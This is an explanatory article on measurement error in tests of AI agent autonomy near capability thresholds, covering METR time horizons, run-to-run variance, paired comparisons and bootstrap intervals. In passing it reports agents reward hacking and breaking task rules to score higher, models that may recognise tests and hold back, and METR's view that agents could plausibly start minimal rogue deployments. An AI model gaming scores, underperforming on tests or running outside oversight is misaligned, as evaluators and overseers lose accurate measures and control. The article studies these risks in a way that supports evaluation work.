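# Measurement error in tests of AI autonomy near capability thresholds

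## What agent tests measure and what autonomy thresholds ask

AI companies and outside evaluators test new models for abilities that could do serious harm. One set of tests measures autonomy, meaning how much a system can get done over hours or days without human direction. Evaluators test an *agent*, which is a language model combined with software called a *scaffold*. The model only produces text, so the scaffold lets it use tools by running the commands in that text, returning the results, and repeating until the agent finishes or exhausts its budget. Evaluators give the agent a fixed set of tasks, the *task suite*, and count how often it succeeds. Developers use the count, along with other evidence, to judge whether the system needs stronger safeguards.

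Long tasks are expensive to build, so test suites contain few of them. As a result, the error in the count is often larger than the gap between a system's score and the threshold.

Much of the public data comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks take humans from about one second to about 30 hours.

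### One agent and one eight-hour task

In one of the longer tasks in that collection, the agent gets a Python backtesting tool, which simulates trades on past market data. The agent has to make the tool about thirty times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, without breaking any existing features. The task takes a skilled professional around eight hours.

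The agent gets written instructions and a computer environment, generally the same ones that METR gives to the people it pays to attempt its tasks. A *run* is one full attempt at a task. In a run, the agent might list the files, read the code, time the program to find the slow part and write a first kernel that fails to compile. It might then fix the error, find that the output no longer matches the original tool's, and keep working. Each step is one pass through the scaffold's loop. METR limits the time and the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

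Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a METR suite that *Think Fast* (2026) describes as having 189 tasks in 78 families of related problems. They include building a basic web server and breaking into a database through a flaw in its queries. When the agent finishes, a scoring program specific to the task checks the files or values it has left behind. Most tasks return a pass or fail. Speed is a matter of degree, so it needs a cut-off, and for HCAST Kwa and colleagues used the target score that the human testers were trying to reach. If the target here is a thirtyfold speed-up, an agent that achieves a 28-fold speed-up gets the same fail as one whose code doesn't compile.

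### From runs to a score

The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR therefore runs each new model six independent times on every task, for a total of about a thousand runs. Software and staff then search the records for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Human reviewers examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

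Averaging an agent's runs at a task gives its success rate there, and averaging those rates gives a score for the whole suite. (Kwa and colleagues give less weight to each task in a large family, so that many variants of one puzzle do not dominate the score.) A score of 50% could come from an agent that passes about half its runs at every task, or from one that passes every run at half the tasks and fails every run at the rest. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed every run at about a third of the tasks, failed every run at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

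METR's best-known figure is the *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take when they complete each task successfully, then fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter.

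A two-hour horizon describes how difficult an agent's tasks are, based on how long they take people. It does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR's testers had never seen the code before, so an employee who knew it well would often need far less time.

### Two abilities that resist direct testing

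One of the two forms of autonomy that matter most here is *autonomous replication*, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto other computers, get the computing power or money it needs to keep running, and operate outside human control. Kwa and colleagues list it, along with developing weapons of mass destruction, among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do.

*Automation of AI research* is the ability to do the work of the people who build AI systems. Sources differ on what counts as "recursive self-improvement" in this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the phrase for the process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human intervention. The process has begun under the looser definition,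 as OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The stricter definition is still some way from being met, since OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

A direct test of replication would have to let a system loose among real servers and real money, with administrators trying to shut it down, and could cause the accident it is supposed to predict. A sealed laboratory network is safer but leaves out most of the opposition, and opposition makes a large difference. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined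 effort to shut it down. A single pass rate would not have been enough to support these judgments, which METR based on benchmark results, open-ended challenges, company information and public evidence.

Research automation is hard to test mainly because research is slow. Nobody can rerun a year-long research programme six times, and it may not be clear until well after the programme ends whether its direction was a good choice. METR has tried to test something closer to real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful.

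Evaluators mostly fall back on proxy tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are relevant because a system that spreads across the internet has to set up servers and perhaps break into them, and a system that does AI research has to write and debug training code. The tasks are also short enough to repeat and well-defined enough for a program to score.

Real work is less tidy than benchmark tasks, and agents seem to do worse at it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual jobs from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates, by his adjusted reading of OpenAI's internal data, that agents there reach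 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a thirty-third of the length that an extrapolation from benchmarks implies. Part of that gap depends on whether task length is measured by the time newcomers or insiders take. Naam allows that this alone might account for a factor of ten, but the remaining factor of about three is harder to explain.

### Thresholds, and how a system ends up on the wrong side

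A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or further assessment. OpenAI, for instance, has a "High" threshold for what it calls AI Self-Improvement, and it gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model meets it, although ability varies by degree. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, which was assessed alongside it, does not.

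A few successes can be strong evidence that a system has an ability, provided that nobody finds cheating in them, but failures are more ambiguous. The agent may be unable to do the task, or the scaffold may have suited it badly, the tokens may have run out, or the test environment may have broken. METR begins each evaluation on a separate set of practice tasks, which it uses to choose a scaffold and look for failures that don't reflect the agent's ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back on it, but the possibility makes a low score less trustworthy.

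The argument that an agent lacks a threshold capability usually relies on its failure at easier proxy tasks. If it cannot finish an eight-hour engineering job with clear instructions, it presumably cannot run a research programme or survive on hostile servers, which require the same skills and more. This argument is reasonable while agents fail the proxy tasks. Once they pass, the main reason to believe they cannot replicate or automate research is gone, although passing does not show that they can, because the proxy tasks are easier.

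A *false negative* is a finding that a system is below a threshold it has crossed, and it leads the developer to continue with safeguards that are too weak. A *false positive* is a finding that a system is above a threshold it has not crossed, and the developer then takes precautions before the policy requires them. The two errors can have very different consequences, and a policy may not specify what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

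### An agent that scores 45%

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on some kind of long task, and the evaluator has 30 such tasks. The agent passes 13 of them on every run, passes one on half its runs, and fails the other 16 every time. Its score is 45%, but it is hard to say whether the agent is below the threshold.

The 30 tasks are a sample of those the evaluator could have written, and a different 30 would have produced a different score. A score like this typically differs from the agent's true rate over all tasks of the kind by about nine points, which gives a range of 36% to 54%, with the threshold inside it. Researchers usually want more certainty, so they report a 95% *confidence interval*, which here is about twice as wide, from 27% to 63%.

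The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole measurement many times with fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. People often take it to mean that there is a 95% chance that this agent's true rate is between 27% and 63%, but that is a different claim and needs further assumptions. The interval also reflects only the errors included in the calculation.

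So the agent may be on either side of the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 50%, which meets the threshold, would score 45% or lower on about three in ten such tests, and an evaluator who looked only at the score would judge it safe each time. The evaluator would need roughly 380 tasks for the whole 95% interval around a score of 45% to fall below the threshold.

No suite of that size exists for tasks of the lengths that now matter. The METR data that Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* cover 228 tasks of all lengths. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already calls the larger suite "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with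 that suite. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. Borderline cases now arise in practice. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

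## Why the same agent scores differently each time

Testing an agent twice on the same tasks usually produces two different scores. Some of the difference is by design, because language models choose their words partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model and the environment in which the agent works. Averaging the results of repeated runs reduces this error but not the error from the choice of tasks, which is often larger when a suite has few long tasks.

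### Random choices and rounding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same instructions should produce the same text every time.

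Even when a model always picks the most probable token, it often doesn't produce the same text twice, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the answer back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips keep more digits than this, but they add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that rounding usually doesn't change which token is most probable, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word, which can change the rest of the text.

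The order of addition changes partly because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argue that a chip can give identical results for an identical batch. But the size of the batch depends on who else is using the server, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the size changes. An evaluator who tests a company's hosted model can't control this.

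On a small test the effect can be large. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changed with the number of chips, the batch size and the number format. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.4 points in one set-up. (This is roughly the typical distance between a single result and the average.) Two models that answer without long reasoning varied by only about 1.9 points in the same number format. Longer answers probably give more chances for a near-tie, and agents produce long outputs.

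Agents also depend on things outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, time limits, slow responses and the rules for retrying a failed request. A download that finishes in one run may time out in the next, and the agent then has to work around the failure. The testing system itself also breaks sometimes, and METR often has to restart runs for this reason.

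### How a small difference changes the result

The model takes the whole record of the run as input at every step, so one changed word alters the probabilities of everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured where pairs of runs first diverge. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

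In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed, looked only there, and inserted the new code in a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

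Most differences in wording are presumably harmless, since agents pass some tasks on every run. They seem more likely to matter when a task involves many decisions. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that usually takes more than 100 steps across several business applications. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a staff-grievance task three times, starting from an identical copy of the software each time, and earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that spends 50 steps on a dead end may not have enough left to recover. But they chose this case because it was dramatic, and on another task one agent got the same low score three times. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer runs to vary more,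 but did not test this.

Pass-or-fail scoring counts all three attempts at the grievance task as fails. Variation in what an agent does affects its score only if the agent passes on some attempts and fails on others. If its chance of passing a task is *p*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for tasks that the agent always passes or always fails, and greatest when its chance is one half. Scores therefore vary most between runs on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which are the tasks a threshold test needs.

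### Sixty thousand runs on 500 tasks

Most researchers run an agent once per task and publish the share of tasks it solves, known as pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this score varies between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has resolved the issue. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran all 12 configurations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

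Each configuration was run on the 500 tasks ten times and received one score per run. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each configuration's ten scores.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
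| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. In three of the six cases, the standard deviation at that setting exceeded 1.5 points. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so an evaluator who chose it for repeatability would have seriously underestimated what that model can do.

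With this much variation, an announced gain of two or three points may be nothing more than a lucky pass. Bjarnason and colleagues used a *power analysis* to work out how many runs it takes to tell a real gain from luck. The number of runs per task, for each of the two agents, is

2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

The 2.8 is the sum of two standard values, 1.96 and 0.84. The first limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gain to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per task. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the number to 36, or 18,000 runs per agent on 500 tasks.

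SWE-bench Verified is also a large suite. With only 30 tasks and the same mix of difficulty, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 6, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

### One task, 52 runs per agent

A suite score averages over many tasks, which hides how much results vary on each task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight as more likely to leave late than a punctual one, measured on one million flights the agent never sees. The program scores 0.7148 before the agent changes it.

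Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. The six average scores lay within 0.0095 of one another. A typical agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so they varied more from run to run than the averages did from agent to agent. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so scoring error did not cause this variation.

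In a comparison of two scaffolds on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Telling two scaffolds apart would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. The design could still detect a real difference when a larger model was used, which raised the average score by 0.0091 (95% confidence interval 0.0066 to 0.0115). Even then, a comparison of one run each would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

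Those figures exclude the ten runs, out of 312, in which the agent broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores of all 312. Occasional cheating is therefore another reason identical runs score differently, and it raises the best scores.

The balance between luck and real differences looks similar in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers 432 set-ups with five runs of each. It attributes about 54% of the variance in score to run-to-run noise and the rest to the set-up.

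### The error of a suite average

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not learn how the agents would do on a different task by rerunning their one task. An evaluator measuring an ability has to allow for variation between tasks as well as between runs. The usual method for language models comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger collection.

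Suppose the suite has *n* tasks and the agent attempts each one *K* times. The agent's average at a single task can differ from its true success rate over the whole collection for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than most. The spread of the agent's success rate from task to task is the *between-task variance*, *B*. The agent may also have been lucky or unlucky in its runs, and the variance of a single run at a fixed task, averaged over tasks, is the *within-task variance*, *W*. Averaging *K* runs divides the luck by *K* and leaves the difficulty of the task unchanged. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, giving *B* + *W*/*K* for one task. Averaging over *n* independent tasks then divides everything by *n*:

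variance of the score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and the agent's true success rate.

A realistic example follows the three-way split that METR found in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Suppose that an agent always passes ten of 30 such tasks, never passes another ten, and passes the last ten half the time. The true success rates are 100%, 0% and 50%, with an average of 50%. The between-task variance is the average squared distance of these rates from 0.5, which is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 1/6. The within-task variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 1/12, because only the last ten tasks have results that vary between attempts.

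| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, six runs each | 180 | 7.8 points |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 7.5 points |
| 60 tasks, one run each | 60 | 6.5 points |

Repeated runs cannot replace additional tasks, because they only show more precisely how the agent does on the tasks the evaluator already has. Running sixty tasks once each gives a more precise score than running thirty tasks any number of times. Six runs per task, which is METR's practice, improve precision here about as much as adding 12 tasks run once each.

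Repeat runs can help more or less than this, depending on how the agent's success rates vary across tasks. Miller gives an example where the rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so most tasks give mixed results. Six runs then reduce the variance of the score by 56%, compared with 28% in the example above. By contrast, the agent that scored 45% in the earlier example had mixed results on only one of its 30 tasks, so unlimited repeats would reduce its standard error only from 9.1 points to 8.9.

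The formula also gives the error that the ten passes through SWE-bench Verified could not measure because they all used the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, a score of 34.4% implies a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226, for one run at a randomly chosen task. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for about half of that. The other half is between-task variance, so the choice of tasks adds an error of about the same size.

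An evaluator could ignore the choice of tasks if only those tasks mattered. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of an important open problem in mathematics, where the goal is to solve that one problem. A capability threshold is different because it concerns a broader ability than speeding up one particular trading tool.

Miller also explains why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the error, even if it worked as intended. If the model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the between-task variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, and repeating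 the run no longer reduces it.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. METR's tasks also come in families, and METR accounts for this in its intervals by resampling whole families at random.

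### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Evaluators often want to know whether a new agent is better than an old one. If both agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can measure the difference between them more precisely than they can measure either agent alone. A suite that happens to be hard lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task. This method, called a *paired comparison*, is standard in statistics, and Miller set it out for language models. The variance of the difference is the sum of the variances of the two agents' scores minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together across tasks.

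Suppose a second agent attempts the 30 tasks in the example. It always passes the same ten tasks as the first agent and always fails the same ten, but it passes the other ten 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the first agent. The second agent's true average is therefore 60%, and the first's is 50%. With six runs per task, each score has a standard error of about eight points. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 11.2 points, and a ten-point gap could easily be luck. If the evaluator instead subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and averages the differences, the standard error falls to 3.8 points, and the gap is unlikely to be luck.

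Repeated runs also help much more in a paired comparison. With one run per task, the error of the paired difference would be 7.2 points, nearly twice as large. Wang also found, in data from many tests, that once researchers pair the results, run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging more runs helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single answers can separate them. Pairing and averaging reduce that to between two and four points.

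Pairing results by task does not help determine whether an agent is above or below a fixed threshold. A policy threshold, such as a 50% success rate, has no task-by-task results to subtract from the agent's, so the full error from the choice of tasks remains.

### Five models under two software systems

In January 2026 METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check the change, METR measured five models under both systems on the same tasks. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

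| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose by about a third and GPT-4o's fell by about a third, though neither the models nor the tasks changed. The two software systems used somewhat different scaffolds, so these shifts combine random variation between runs with any effect of the software.

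Every estimate falls inside the interval from the other system, but METR points out that these intervals are too wide for judging the variation between runs, because they allow for drawing entirely different tasks and here the tasks were the same. A paired test of the task scores was more sensitive, and it showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not score significantly higher under Vivaria, and its horizon had moved in the opposite direction.

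METR then repeated the comparison for three of the models on its enlarged suite, and the differences almost disappeared. o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect, so its earlier advantage under Vivaria may have depended on the tasks in the old suite.

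## How a time horizon and its confidence interval are calculated

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on the whole task suite. It calculates the confidence interval by repeating the fit on randomly resampled versions of the data. For the strongest agents, both the estimate and the interval depend heavily on the suite's longest tasks, which are also the scarcest.

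### The length of a task

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. METR takes the *geometric mean* of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. This gives one very slow person less influence. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, and horizons would rise with them.

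METR has no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. For these tasks, an expert estimates how long a human would take.

### Weighting related tasks

Before fitting the curve, METR reduces the influence of large task families. Fithian counts 79 families in the suite METR introduced in January 2026. The smallest have one task and the largest about 20.

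Each task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family has a weight of 4, compared with 1 for a task that is alone in its family. The large family would count 16 times as much as the single task if all tasks had equal weight, and the same as the single task if all families had equal weight. METR found that removing the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

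### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, *p*, falls with task length, *t*, along an S-shaped curve:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The *logistic function*, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural, and taking logarithms makes the curve depend on ratios between task lengths. Going from one hour to two changes the expression inside σ by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

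The fit has to find two numbers for each agent. One is *h*, the 50% time horizon. When a task's length equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half. The other is *β*, the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success if the slope is 1, and divides them by about 1.5 if the slope is 0.6.

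METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. The software looks for the curve with the highest total, over all tasks, of

weight × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

Here *S* is the agent's observed success rate at a task. If it passes on four of six runs, *S* is two thirds. Without the weight, a curve that predicts a 67% chance of success scores −0.64 on this task, and one that predicts 90% scores −0.84. The first curve fits this task better, but a single curve has to fit all the tasks at once, so it misses most of them by some amount.

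Fithian formally defines the 50% horizon as the time a task takes a human at which an agent's success rate, averaged over tasks of that length in some larger collection, equals 50%. The horizon is defined only relative to that collection, so a collection with more of the work the agent is good at would give it a longer horizon.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the task length has to satisfy

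(*h*/*t*)^*β* = 4

Taking the root of both sides gives *h*/*t* = 4^(1/*β*), and therefore

80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Figures in the same analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons determine the whole curve. The first is 10.3 times the second, so 4^(1/*β*) is 10.3 and *β* is log 4 divided by log 10.3, or about 0.6.

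| Task length | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows are extrapolated using the assumed shape of the curve. The data don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would pass a third of 40-hour tasks or none of them.

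The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually flat. In the older results of Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio is ten. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. An agent that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, and METR warns that this can lower its 80% horizon even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task. The formula is even less reliable at higher success rates. At 99%, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, and estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

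### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized each curve by the square of its slope, so it chose a flatter curve than the most probable one. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a fit from following noise, a practice called *regularization*, but METR calls this one a mistake.

The penalty flattened the fitted curve, which made the 50% horizon too long for strong agents and too short for weak ones. A strong agent passes most of the tasks in the suite, so most of its data lie on the part of the curve above 50%, and a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. The reverse happens for a weak agent, which fails most of the tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but generally raised 80% horizons. It cut METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 14 hours 30 minutes,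 by about a sixth.

Many figures still in circulation predate the correction. They include all the horizons, intervals and doubling times that METR published in January 2026, the often-quoted horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the horizons in METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect. Mixing these uncorrected figures with later ones makes progress in early 2026 look slower than it was, because the older estimates for strong models are slightly too high.

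### Redrawing the data

METR cannot write hundreds of new tasks every time it wants to know how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. It uses a *bootstrap* instead, a standard method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for the larger collection and draws new samples from it. METR's bootstrap is *hierarchical* because it draws at three levels, as METR describes:

1. The software draws families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as the suite contains. Some families come up twice or more, and about 37% do not come up at all.
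2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, it draws runs in the same way.

It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, it discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons. The range of the remaining horizons is the 95% confidence interval. METR says that reproducing its full analysis takes around 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals.

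Drawing whole families first makes the interval wider, and rightly so, because related tasks are not independent evidence.

The interval shows how much the horizon would vary if METR ran the agent on a fresh set of similar tasks. It doesn't cover kinds of tasks that METR never wrote, because the bootstrap only redraws from existing tasks. Every redraw uses the same S-shaped curve and the same human times, so the interval leaves out errors in either. It also leaves out any cheating that reviewers miss.

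*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Some redraws happen to leave out most of the long tasks that the agent fails, so the curve falls very slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the length of the longest task. Redraws that leave out successes have a less extreme effect, because many shorter tasks still limit how low the horizon can go.

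METR's researchers read the intervals literally. When Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, one of the method's main authors wrote for METR that the model's "true" horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

### What a few long tasks can do

The January suite has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 very short ones from SWAA, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The short tasks were important for measuring models such as GPT-2, but they provide almost no information about where a strong agent's success rate falls to 50%. To locate that point, METR relies on the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR reports that it has measured human times for only five of these and uses estimates for the other 26.

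A rough calculation shows why 31 tasks are not enough. With about 30 tasks, an agent's success rate has a standard error of eight or nine percentage points. The resulting error in the horizon depends on the slope of the curve, *β*. Near the 50% point, multiplying a task's length by e (about 2.7) lowers the success rate by roughly *β*/4, which is 25 points when *β* is 1 but only 15 points when *β* is 0.6. The same error in the success rate therefore moves the horizon further on a flatter curve. The 95% interval extends by a factor of about two in each direction when *β* is 1, and about three when *β* is 0.6.

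The published intervals are close to this. METR says they have usually extended about a factor of two each way, and more for recent models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of 3.6 on average. A flat curve and a shortage of long tasks therefore make each other's effects worse, and both currently affect estimates for strong agents.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The table shows how the 50% horizons of seven models changed, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. All these figures predate the March correction.

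| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
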